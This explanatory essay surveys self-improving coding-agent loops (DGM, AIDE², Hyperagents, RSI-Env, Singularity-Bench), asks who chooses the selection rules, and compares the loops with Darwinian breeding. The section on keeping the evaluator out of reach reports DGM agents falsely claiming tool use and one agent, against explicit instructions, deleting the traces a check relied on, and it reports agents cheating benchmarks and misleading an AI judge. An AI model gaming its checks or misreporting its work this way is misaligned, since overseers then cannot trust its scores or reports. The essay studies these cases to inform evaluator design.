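4. A program tests the child on ten tasks. If the child can still edit code, it takes 50 more.
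5. The child enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the program discards it.

On SWE-bench, an agent was tested on 140 more tasks only if it solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. The researchers chose the 40% threshold after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs.

The second step limits how much of the improvement is the agent's own. An outside model that never changes, o1, decides what to work on, and the parent agent writes the code. Zhang and colleagues think an agent could in principle do its own diagnosis. People wrote o1's prompt, asking for a single plan that would help with any software project and forbidding a kind of loop that could leave the agent stuck. The prompt also includes the private tests for the failed task, which the agent doesn't see during evaluation. Zhang and colleagues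 inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorized answers.

The DGM adds any working child to its archive, even one that scores worse than its parent, because it might lead to something better. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. AIDE²'s rule, which keeps only a new best version, would have rejected both. The DGM's rule still removed about half the children on SWE-bench, because only 51.3% of them retained the ability to edit code.

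#### Results and ablations

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks the researchers used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is consistent with selection having inflated the score on the 50 tasks.

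The agents' changes included tools for viewing particular lines and replacing particular pieces of text, and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt. Some of these gains transferred well to other models and benchmarks. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in selecting it. But the agent evolved on Polyglot beat the starting agent by little more than one point when either of two Claude models replaced the original model.

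Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed or replaced:

| Version | How it works | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | No changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed improver | The starting agent writes every change, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy selection | Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
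| Full DGM | Agents modify themselves, and the formula picks parents | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the agent could still rewrite itself, but it gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. With a fixed improver and the researchers' rules for keeping an archive and choosing parents, it gained 19 and 14 points. The human-written rules alone therefore produced larger gains than a changing improver alone. Letting the improver change as well added another 11 and 10 points, so the rules don't explain the whole gain. Replacing greedy selection with the formula added almost as much, about 10 and 8 points.

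The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the run without an archive and the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 each. Some of that difference may result from the full run's success, since agents that pass the first ten tasks go on to longer and more expensive tests. Luck is a less likely explanation for the full DGM's higher scores, at least on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

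#### The parent-selection formula

Zhang and colleagues state that the DGM can't modify its archive maintenance or parent selection, and they leave that possibility to future work. The formula for choosing parents is therefore entirely a human choice:

```
sigmoid-scaled performance   s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(-λ (α_i - α_0)))
novelty bonus                h_i = 1 / (1 + n_i)
unnormalized weight          w_i = s_i h_i
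selection probability        p_i = w_i / (sum of all w_j)
```

Here α_i is an agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n_i is the number of its children that can edit code. The first line converts the score into a value on an S-shaped curve. The researchers set the midpoint of the curve, α_0, to 0.5 and its steepness, λ, to 10. Agents with perfect scores can't be parents, but every other agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen.

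Suppose the archive holds three agents. Agent A scores 0.20 and has no children. Its performance value is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047, and its novelty bonus is 1, so its weight is also 0.047. The same calculation for all three gives:

| Agent | Score | Children | s | h | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 26.4% |
| B | 0.35 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.333 | 0.061 | 33.8% |
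| C | 0.50 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 39.8% |

C's performance value is more than ten times A's, but C has already had six children, so the odds are fairly even. They depend heavily on λ:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.6% | 29.6% | 19.8% |
| 10 (the researchers' choice) | 26.4% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 17.6% | 79.6% |

When λ is 5, the weakest agent is the most likely parent. When λ is 20, the strongest agent is chosen about four times in five, and A hardly ever reproduces. The agents and their scores are the same in every row. Whoever sets λ can determine which of A and C has descendants without looking at either agent.

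### AIDE²

AIDE² lets the machine rewrite a selection rule, although not the outermost one. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far.
2. The new research agent works on a set of tasks until its budget runs out. It sees a public score for each solution it tries.
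3. It submits one solution per task, and a program scores these on hidden data.
4. The average hidden score, over several runs of each task, becomes the agent's grade.
5. If the grade is the best so far, the new agent becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

Srikanth and colleagues chose three kinds of tasks: machine learning, optimization puzzles, and improving other agents' scaffolds. They wanted enough variety to favor general methods over tricks that work on one task. They also supplied the starting agent, a pared-down version of an earlier one.

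AIDE² could change its research agent's search rules. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries improving its best solution with a different strategy. It also adds reminders of recent errors to its prompts, but only when at least 15% of its attempts have bugs. AIDE² set that threshold, whereas people set λ for the DGM.

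One change affected the evaluation. A scoring script for one task failed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the fault when it could have exploited it. Still, the episode shows that people may wrongly think they have put the evaluator out of the system's reach.

The final agent's largest advantage on the outside benchmarks was in weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover. Its gain in forecasting skill was 0.793, compared with 0.404 for the agent the company's engineers had built. On a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, the two agents were nearly tied, at 19.9% and 19.6%. The final agent also produced fewer solutions that looked fast in an isolated test but lost that advantage in real use. The rate of such solutions fell from 55% to 32%, although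 nobody had selected for this reduction.

Unlike in the DGM, the agent writing the changes stayed the same throughout the main run. It was the engineers' own agent, and it used a more powerful language model than the research agents it rewrote did. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) find in their robot-skills paper, *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, that this use of the term is now established for software agents. Their own system also has a fixed improver, and they describe its recursion as "over the artifact, not over the author".

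Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent could serve as the improver. They ran the outer loop three times with the agent from step 47 in charge and three times with the engineers' agent. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the other, but they consider three runs each too few to show a difference. Someone who thinks only a changing improver matters would therefore rank AIDE² below the DGM, even though AIDE² leaves more of the search rules to the machine.

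### Who chose what

The ADAS column describes the version that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt.

| Choice | ADAS | AlphaEvolve | DGM | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or evaluator | Researchers | User | Researchers | Researchers |
| Search space | Researchers: the coding agents' code | User: the code to improve | Researchers: the agent's own code | Researchers: the research agent's code |
| Improver | Researchers: the starting agent, throughout | Google: Gemini models | Researchers: o1 for diagnosis, and each parent for the coding | Researchers: the engineers' agent, throughout |
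| Archive rule | Researchers: keep every working agent | Google: keep top-ranked, correct programs | Researchers: keep every working agent | Researchers: record all agents and their grades |
| Parent selection | Researchers: a formula | Google: evolutionary techniques | Researchers: a formula | Researchers: the best agent so far |
| Acceptance condition | Researchers: the agent can still edit code | Google: correctness and rank, using the user's scores | Researchers: the agent compiles and can still edit code | Researchers: a higher grade than any earlier agent |
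| Content of each change | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Verdict on each change | A program | A program | A program | A program |

In all four systems, people wrote the rules before the run and a program applied them. AI wrote the changes, and none of the four loops required a person to approve each one. Zhang and colleagues monitored the DGM's code and scores as it ran, but its algorithm had no step in which they chose which agents survived.

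A rule that people choose once can restrict every later version. Lu demonstrated this for the search space, using very simple programs and no language model. A search that could edit only some parts of a program with eight inputs could reach 81 different functions, while one that could edit every operation could reach 2,187. Feedback from failed tests cut the average number of checks in the larger space from 1,094 to about 10, but no improvement in searching could reach the functions that the restriction excluded. The DGM has far more freedom because Python code can express any computation, but its agents couldn't retrain their language models or rewrite λ.

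People judged particular results between and after runs. AlphaEvolve's users revised their scoring when the solutions were invalid, and Google used the new scheduling method in its data centers. Zhang and colleagues decided not to deploy any of the DGM's agents in real software development.

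## What happens when the system sets its own goals and selection rules

In the evolutionary pipelines, AI wrote changes under rules that people had written. Researchers have since let AI make more of the choices, including how the improver works, which version to modify next, what to get better at, and how to build most of the software that AI development needs. The AI systems' choices sometimes work as well as people's and occasionally work better, but some make the systems worse. People kept control of the final evaluation in all of these experiments.

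### Hyperagents

The DGM depends on better coders also being better at improving themselves. If its benchmark measured poetry instead, the highest-scoring agent in the archive might be no better than the others at editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this dependence in *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November 2026).

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the benchmark measures, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. Both start out very simple. The task agent calls a language model once and returns the answer, and the meta agent has a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The meta agent also has access to earlier versions, their scores and the number of iterations left. The DGM uses an outside model, o1, to choose what to work on, but the hyperagent does not.

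The meta agent can change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and order of operations, as well as how often the program calls the language model. In the main experiments it can't change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of iterations or the parent-selection rule. Zhang and colleagues fixed these to keep the runs comparable and to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. They point out that every working system keeps something fixed, even if only the hardware and the objective.

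#### Comparison with human customization

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two kinds of work besides coding. In paper review, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, an agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements as it learns. During the run, agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which works better if the robot jumps than if it stands tall.

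They ran each method five times for 100 iterations. From each run they took the agent with the best validation or training score and tested it on tasks that had played no part in selection. For comparison, they also ran the original DGM and a version whose fixed instructions they had rewritten by hand to suit the new tasks. The table gives the median of the five runs:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
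|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, but the starting meta agent writes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than the original DGM and both reduced versions of itself, but its lead over the customized DGM isn't statistically significant on either task. With five runs, the test Zhang and colleagues used can reach the usual threshold only if the same method wins all five comparisons, so it could easily miss a modest advantage. The safest conclusion is that the hyperagents did about as well as a system researchers had adapted by hand, which is useful because nobody had to adapt the hyperagents.

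The zeros for paper review make the gain look larger than it was. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because its language model couldn't judge papers. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right on 49% of them, so an agent can get about half the answers right without any judgment. Much of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning to use the required format. An AI reviewer from an earlier project, which scored 0.630, is a better point of comparison.

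The hyperagents could redesign their own improver, but this gave them no advantage in coding over the DGM, whose instructions already suited that work. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the DGM had reached 30.7%.

#### Did the improver get better?

The meta agents made several changes to how they worked that nobody had asked for. They began to record scores across iterations and store notes about what had succeeded. In one set of notes, they recorded that a revision had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and proposed explicit grounds for rejection. Some versions also planned ambitious changes when many iterations remained and cautious ones near the end.

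Such changes might look sensible without helping. To find out, Zhang and colleagues used a measure called improvement@50:

```
improvement@50 = test score of the best task agent produced in 50 iterations
                 - test score of the task agent at the start
```

The "best" agent is the one with the highest validation score, so the test score doesn't affect the selection. The meta agent doesn't change during the 50 iterations, so the measure captures only how well it improves a task agent, not how well it improves itself. The engineer at the second bank ran the same kind of comparison when she gave two proposers the same starting agent and budget.

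The new task was to grade solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots and transferred either the whole program or just one part of it:

| Part transferred | Median improvement@50 | The five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
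| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

Agents from the customized DGM also had a median of 0.0 when transferred. This is good evidence that the hyperagents' improver got better and that the improvement wasn't specific to papers or robots. Every run with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54, and only one run without it did. The experiment is a clear test of the view that only a changing improver matters.

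The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the starting agent again scored 0.0 due to its answer format. Part of the 0.63 therefore comes from fixing a formatting problem that the original meta agent mostly failed to fix in 50 iterations.

The advantage also shrank in longer runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system, whose meta agent could keep changing, on math grading for 200 iterations. It reached 0.640 when it started with transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started with the original one, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The transferred improvements gave it a head start, but there is little sign that they made progress accelerate. Gains in these experiments leveled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and evaluation never changed.

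People also wrote the formula that selected which hyperagents to transfer. It takes each descendant's improvement over the agent, multiplies it by 0.6 for every generation separating the two, and averages the results. If a child scores 0.10 higher than the agent, that gain counts as 0.06, while the same gain in a grandchild counts as 0.036. The formula therefore favors agents whose descendants improved on them, and these aren't necessarily the agents with the highest scores.

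### Letting the system rewrite parent selection

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, but kept the evaluator fixed. The system began by picking parents at random. After that, the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents using the rule in its own code.

They compared this with random selection throughout and with their own rule, which resembles the DGM's formula. Each method again had five runs. The scores are averages over paper review and robot rewards, and the starting agent's average was 0.030:

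| Parent selection | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Rewritten by the system | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Written by the researchers | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

The system's rules closed about 60% of the gap between random choice and the researchers' rule. None of the differences is statistically significant, so their ranking could be due to chance. The experiment does show that a system can take over this choice and still make progress.

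In every run, the hyperagents replaced random choice within a few iterations with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound. It gives each agent a value and favors agents that score well or have few children:

```
value = score + w × √( ln(all children + 1) / (own children + 1) )
```

The weight *w* determines how much an untried agent benefits. Suppose the agents in an archive have 20 children in total. Agent A has a score of 0.3 and no children, while agent B has a score of 0.8 and eight children. If *w* is 0.2, A's value is 0.65 and B's is 0.92, so B is the next parent. If *w* is 0.5, A is the next parent because its value is 1.17 and B's is 1.09. Some of the hyperagents' rules adjusted this weight, for example by raising it 40% when the scores had stopped varying much. In the DGM, people set the corresponding number once and never changed it.

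This method was very probably in the language model's training data, so the hyperagents didn't invent it, but they did identify it as suited to the problem. They then added bonuses for diversity, recent agents and top performers. Zhang and colleagues think the resulting rules were too complicated and too sensitive to work reliably.

The design of the experiment may also have limited the hyperagents. The newest agent picks the parents even if its selection rule is poor, and nothing in the loop compares selection rules. A hyperagent can read the past scores and draw its own conclusions, but it would need many iterations to learn whether a rule had found good ancestors. The researchers, by contrast, could rely on what they and others had learned from earlier experiments.

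### Letting the system choose what to improve

The hyperagents chose how to improve but not what to improve at. In the three settings of RSI-Env, Qu and colleagues varied how much their system could choose what to improve at by giving it no direction, a broad goal or a named benchmark.

Each run started from the same language model, which has 27 billion parameters, and a minimal scaffold. It had up to ten rounds of three hours each. The table covers the runs in which the system improved itself without seeing any benchmark results:

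| Goal | Hard science questions | Competition math | Terminal tasks | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| No direction | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Using tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

With no direction, the system's science gain was equivalent to about 16 of the 198 questions, but its math gain was only one question out of 30. Each of the three runs with a broad goal improved somewhat in the area Qu and colleagues had named but got worse at something else. The best math result came from the run meant to improve tool use.

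"No direction" is a slight exaggeration. Qu and colleagues still told the system to improve its capabilities, avoid losing existing ones, and write its own tests to measure progress, so it chose a specific aim within a general one set by people. In nearly 29 hours, it produced one new version, with a changed scaffold and the same weights. That version answered 24 fewer of the 500 factual questions correctly than the original, despite the instruction to avoid such losses. Either the system's own tests missed the decline, or they detected it and the system still didn't try something else.

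A system that chooses its own goals also chooses what to measure, so it may not detect damage in an area it has stopped measuring. Researchers can make the same mistake, but Qu and colleagues could see what had happened because they had four outside benchmarks, while the system had none.

#### With a named benchmark

Seeing benchmark results helped the system in two of three cases. On the terminal tasks, which are practical jobs an agent does by typing commands, it solved 16 of 89 (18.0%), compared with 13 under the broad goal of using tools. In math it scored 60.0%, compared with 53.3% under the reasoning goal, although the run aimed at tool use scored higher than both.

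The exception was SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 65.6% when the goal named the benchmark and its results were available, whereas the broad knowledge goal had raised it to 88.0%. Qu and colleagues don't explain the drop. The loop could keep the worse version because its acceptance rule ignored the scores, so the human choice of goal was of little use in this case without a selection rule to enforce it.

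Qu and colleagues also tried two stronger AI models as outside improvers, giving each up to 30 hours. Without direction, GPT-5.6 Sol made ten changes to the scaffold in 1.3 hours, and the math score fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. GPT-6 Astra raised the score to 60.0% in about seven hours. A more capable model doesn't necessarily make better choices about what to change or when to stop.

All these figures come from one run per setting, so some of the differences could be chance. The runs also covered few generations. In the knowledge run, the system changed its scaffold and reached 85.0% on the factual questions. The changed system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its model on them, which raised its score to 88.0%. The second step did come from an improved version, but two steps are too few to tell whether the gains would continue, speed up or stop.

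### Opening most of the development stack

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a much wider range of choices. Each agent gets a small amount of starting code, powerful computers, and between four and twelve hours to build a working system. The six tasks cover the main stages of AI development, from training a language model to running many models at once on a cluster of machines. The agent can decide nearly everything about the design, but people set each task's objective and how to score it.

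Zhou and colleagues compared the results with systems that human experts had built, on the same hardware. They tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold. The best was the model Claude Opus 5.5 with the scaffold Claude Code:

| Task | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Human-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | Error in predicting text (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 |
| Prepare a model for further training | Accuracy after that training | 0.319 | 0.175 |
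| Train a coding agent by trial and error | Share of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| Build software that serves a large model | Simulated income per processor-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 |
| Build a scaffold for a coding agent | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| Manage a cluster | Score for speed and completion | 0.510 | 0.460 |

Averaged over the six tasks, Opus 5.5's results were 1.25 times as good as those of the human-built systems, while the other ten combinations averaged 0.60 times. The second task, where Opus 5.5 did 1.8 times as well, raised its average considerably. Without that task, the average is about 1.14. Its lead in building a scaffold came from one extra bug fix. Without that fix, it would have scored about 0.40, below the human-built scaffold.

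Opus 5.5 often wrote its own selection rules. When it trained the coding agent, it set aside 56 tasks and used them in six rounds of tests to decide which version to submit. When it prepared a model for further training, it found through its own tests that the model was answering some coding problems in the wrong form, so it added suitable examples. It generally set its rules for choosing between versions before it saw the results.

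Other agents made poor use of the same freedom. On the second task, five of the 11 did worse than a simple mix of equal amounts of every available dataset. Four of those five would have produced a better model by skipping the preparation altogether. The task's designers could have prevented this by choosing the data themselves, but that would also have prevented Opus 5.5 from finding its much better mixture.

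The agents also decided when to stop. Zhou and colleagues repeated the model-serving task with Opus 5.5 at lower effort settings, and it finished early every time, although it was told to use all 12 hours. The software from a run that stopped after 7.2 hours earned $7.31 per processor-hour, less than the human-built system, while the software from a 9.4-hour run earned $11.07. The agent also made weaker design choices in the shorter run, so stopping early was not the only reason for the lower income. For example, the software from that run processed requests in the order they arrived, while the software from the longer run prioritized those that needed less new processing.

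These experiments tested whether agents can do the work of AI development, but they didn't close a self-improvement loop, because no system that an agent built went on to build the next one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are much smaller than real AI development, and describe the benchmark as a proxy for the skills that recursive self-improvement would require.

### Why people keep the evaluator out of reach

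If a system can change the standard it has to meet, its score can rise without any improvement in the system. Suppose a museum's agent for answering visitors' questions gets 60 out of 100 test questions right. If the agent is allowed to edit the test, it can delete the 40 questions it got wrong and score 100%, but visitors would get the same answers as before.

A good edit can require the same permission as a bad one. If the agent notices that five of the museum's model answers are wrong, correcting them would improve the test and also raise the agent's score. The deletion would raise the score too, so a higher score doesn't show which edit the agent made. In a real case, AIDE² repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited.

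The Gödel machine deals with the problem by requiring a proof that any new standard is better according to the old one. Empirical systems have no such proofs, so their designers usually put the test somewhere the system can't edit. This doesn't always work. In a side experiment with the DGM, some agents falsely claimed to have used tools, for instance to run tests. The researchers wrote a check that looked for traces of real tool use in the agents' records, and asked the system to fix the problem. Against explicit instructions, one agent got a perfect score by removing the traces that the check relied on, so the check could no longer detect the remaining false claims.

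The agent edited the evidence that the check used, but not the check itself. That evidence was part of the agent's own code and so within its search space. Keeping an evaluator out of reach therefore means protecting its inputs as well. Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, had a similar problem decades earlier, when one of its rules gained a high value by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

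Zhou and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by telling AI models to cheat on their six tasks. Some attacks succeeded on every task against a widely used testing framework. Adding an AI judge to inspect the submitted work didn't stop them all, partly because an agent could mislead the judge. The researchers then separated agents more strictly from the grading process and kept a record that agents could neither read nor change. This version caught every attack tried in the study, though a future agent may find others.

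Protecting the evaluator also prevents the system from correcting tests that are wrong or replacing tests that have become too easy. Zhang and colleagues list their fixed tasks and evaluation among the limitations of hyperagents, and suggest letting the system generate new tasks as it improves. An intermediate arrangement would let a system propose changes to its tests but require each change to be approved by people or pass a second set of tests, so that the system couldn't succeed simply by lowering the standard.

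### Search, exposure and acceptance

Editing some rules is riskier than editing others. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, Lu distinguishes edits by how they affect the set of tasks a system can get past its checker. Some edits only help the system find acceptable answers sooner. Others change exposure, which is the evidence the system may present, or acceptance, which is what the checker will pass.

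Suppose a library has an agent that dates old photographs. A checker accepts a date only if the agent submits evidence that proves it. By default the agent may use only the photograph, but it can ask for permission to use the library's catalog.

| Edit | Kind | Can it now date photographs that it could never date before? |
|---|---|---|
| It looks at cars first, and needs 5 attempts where it used to need 40 | Search | No |
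| It uses the catalog without asking | Exposure, by default | No, since it could already have asked |
| It uses newspaper archives, which nobody allowed before | Exposure, beyond the old limit | Possibly |
| The checker starts to accept proof based on clothing styles | Acceptance | Possibly |

Any of these edits could increase the number of photographs that the agent dates in a week, so you can't tell from a higher score which kind of edit was made. Lu proves that an edit can't make any new task achievable if the new checker passes nothing that the old one would have rejected and the new version by default uses only evidence that the old one could have used with permission.

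Applying the labels takes care, because a check can often go in either of two places. The library could ban blurry photographs as evidence, or let the agent submit them and have the checker reject them. Either way, the agent can date the same photographs. Lu therefore compares what a system can get accepted overall, rather than which components have changed.

His framework also assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If the library's agent edited the checker to accept any date, every photograph would pass, but the agent would be no better at dating them. Lu's theorem doesn't apply to that case. Acceptance edits are therefore the most dangerous kind to hand over, because someone has to establish that the new checker is still right before anyone can rely on its verdicts.

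Under this classification, most of the changes the hyperagents made to their own methods would probably count as search edits. Notes on past results and new rules for choosing parents help a system find better versions, but they don't change the evaluator or the underlying model. Such edits are relatively safe to leave to the system, because a bad parent-selection rule wastes time but doesn't make a poor agent look good.

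A benchmark alone can't show that an edit has brought a new task within reach. Lu's experiment with very simple programs includes an example small enough to check by hand. A program reads four switches. It combines the first two, combines the last two, and then combines the two results. Each combination uses one of three operations: AND (on if both are on), OR (on if at least one is on), or XOR (on if exactly one is on). The system may change the first two operations, but the last one must be AND.

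The program should output "on" when the first two switches are both on or the last two are both on. Suppose only the first two are on, so the correct output is "on". All three operations turn two "offs" into "off", so the second pair gives "off" whatever the system does. The final AND then gives "off" as well. The system can't find a correct program by searching unless somebody lets it change the final operation.

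That argument covers every program the system could ever write under the old permission, while a finite run covers only the versions it happened to produce. After 50 iterations of math grading, the original meta agent had a median improvement of 0.0, but this didn't prove that it could never produce a useful grader. When Zhang and colleagues let the system modify its own meta agent and gave it 200 iterations, it started from the same place and reached 0.610.

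## Breeding, natural selection and who does the creative work

In the evolutionary pipelines, people had a role much like a breeder's, and the AI had one much like the animals'. The animals vary, and the breeder decides which of them reproduce. Asking whether people or the AI deserve credit for a better coding agent is much like asking whether the breeder or the horses deserve credit for a faster horse.

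### What breeders contribute

Darwin begins *The Origin of Species* with breeding on farms and in pigeon lofts. He argues that breeders can't make the variations they want. They have to wait, for example, until a bird hatches with a slightly unusual tail, and then breed from it. Their power comes from accumulating these variations: "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up".

Breeders need skill to add up small variations. Darwin thought that fewer than one man in a thousand had the eye and judgment to become an eminent breeder. Sheep breeders in Saxony put their merinos on a table and studied them three times, months apart, before choosing the best. The pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright said he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for a head and beak.

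But much selection is unplanned. People who keep pointers breed from their best dogs to get good dogs, not to change the breed, but over centuries the breed changes anyway. Darwin calls this unconscious selection. Whoever first chose a pigeon with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" of the fantail, the breed that eventually descended from it. Breeders also change traits they aren't selecting for. Pigeons with short beaks have small feet, so someone who selects for beak length also changes the feet.

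Darwin's account of breeding offers a lot of support for the view that human selection disqualifies a loop. He says that domestic breeds are adapted to people's "use or fancy", not to the animals' own good, and a coding agent that people select by benchmark is adapted to the benchmark in the same way. People also credit breeders, rather than the horses themselves, with producing racehorses. Lord Somerville, one of Darwin's sources, wrote that sheep breeders seemed to have drawn a perfect form on a wall and then given it life.

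The other side can point out that no breeder could have made a fantail pigeon just by deciding to. The variations had to come from the pigeons, and the breeders who chose among them didn't know what the result would be. If the AI supplies the changes, it does the part of the work that a breeder can't.

Darwin also gives a case that counts against the view that people only set the pace of change. Two farmers, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, each kept a flock of Leicester sheep descended from the same stock and bred it for more than fifty years without bringing in other sheep. By the end, the flocks looked like different varieties, which neither man had intended. This resembles a replacement test because the flocks had the same starting point but different selectors, although chance or different pastures may have contributed.

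### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with a short formula:

```
R = h² × S
```

Suppose a flock of hens lays an average of 100 eggs a year, and the farmer breeds only from birds whose genes and upbringing have given them an average of 110. (For simplicity, assume that she can rate the roosters on the same scale.)

| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
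| S, the selection differential | The average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population | 110 − 100 = 10 |
| h², the heritability | The share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents reliably pass on | 0.4 |
| R, the response | The average of the offspring minus the old average of the population | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The offspring average 104 eggs. The parents' other six came from things their chicks don't inherit, such as a warmer corner of the barn.

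A version of this applies to software. An agent's copies inherit all its code, so the only part of its score they don't inherit is the part due to luck in the test. When equally good agents differ only in luck, heritability (h²) is zero, and copies of the top scorer will, on average, score the same as the original group, however large the selection differential (S) was.

S and h² each depend on both the breeder and the animals. The farmer can find parents that average 110 only if the hens differ enough. If egg numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, she gets such parents by keeping roughly the best 38%. If the standard deviation is 5, keeping the same share gives her parents that average 105 and, at the same heritability, offspring that average 102.

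She can also raise the heritability by feeding and housing all the hens more evenly. A standard deviation of 10 means a variance of 100, and with an h² of 0.4, heritable differences account for 40 of it. More even conditions might cut the other 60 to 30. Heritability then rises to 40/70, or about 0.57, and parents ten points above average have offspring 5.7 points above it, even though the hens' genes haven't changed. Researchers raise heritability in a population of agents in the same way when they make a benchmark less noisy.

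### Why nobody can divide the credit

If the farmer chose parents at random, S would be zero and the offspring would average 100. If the hens differed only in how well they had eaten, h² would be zero and the offspring would again average 100. Either change would eliminate the whole gain of four eggs, so crediting each side with what would be lost without it assigns credit for eight eggs in total, twice the actual gain.

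A more careful rule would average what each side adds when it joins first and when it joins second. The side that joins first adds nothing, and the side that joins second adds all four eggs, so each gets credit for two. But this rule gives each side 50% whatever numbers go into the equation, so a brilliant breeder with a poor flock would get the same share as a careless breeder with an excellent one.

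The geneticist Richard Lewontin examined the general problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), where he objected to the way people used heritability to explain human traits. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he says, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. It makes even less sense to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertilizer and how much to water, because causes that interact have no separate amounts to measure.

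In a self-improvement loop, the improver and the selector contribute different things to the same result, so the credit can't be divided by measuring what each contributed. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for Eurisko's tournament wins and the program 40%. That split makes sense as arithmetic only if their contributions could be counted separately and added, like the bricks laid by two bricklayers.

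The DGM's results show this kind of interaction. On SWE-bench, self-modification and the archive together gained 8 points more than the sum of what each gained alone. Unless those points came from chance or the full run's larger budget, they came from the combination, and nobody can say whether the agents or the people who wrote the archive rule deserve credit for them.

#### Comparing loops instead

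Scientists can't say how much of one person's height, for example, comes from genes, so they often ask instead how much of the variation in height within a population is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin accepts that this can be calculated but argues that it answers a different question, because the result depends on which genes and environments the population contains.

Suppose ten laboratories use the same acceptance rule but different improvers. All the systematic variation in their results comes from the improvers. If they instead share one improver but use different acceptance rules, all of that variation comes from the rules. Someone who studied only the first case might conclude that selection hardly matters, even though none of the laboratories would have made progress without it.

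Lewontin allows that an analysis of variance can predict how quickly selection will change a population if it separates out the right kind of genetic variation. The breeder's equation makes this prediction. A farmer can use a heritability (h²) of 0.4 to forecast next year's egg production, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the production is due to the hens.

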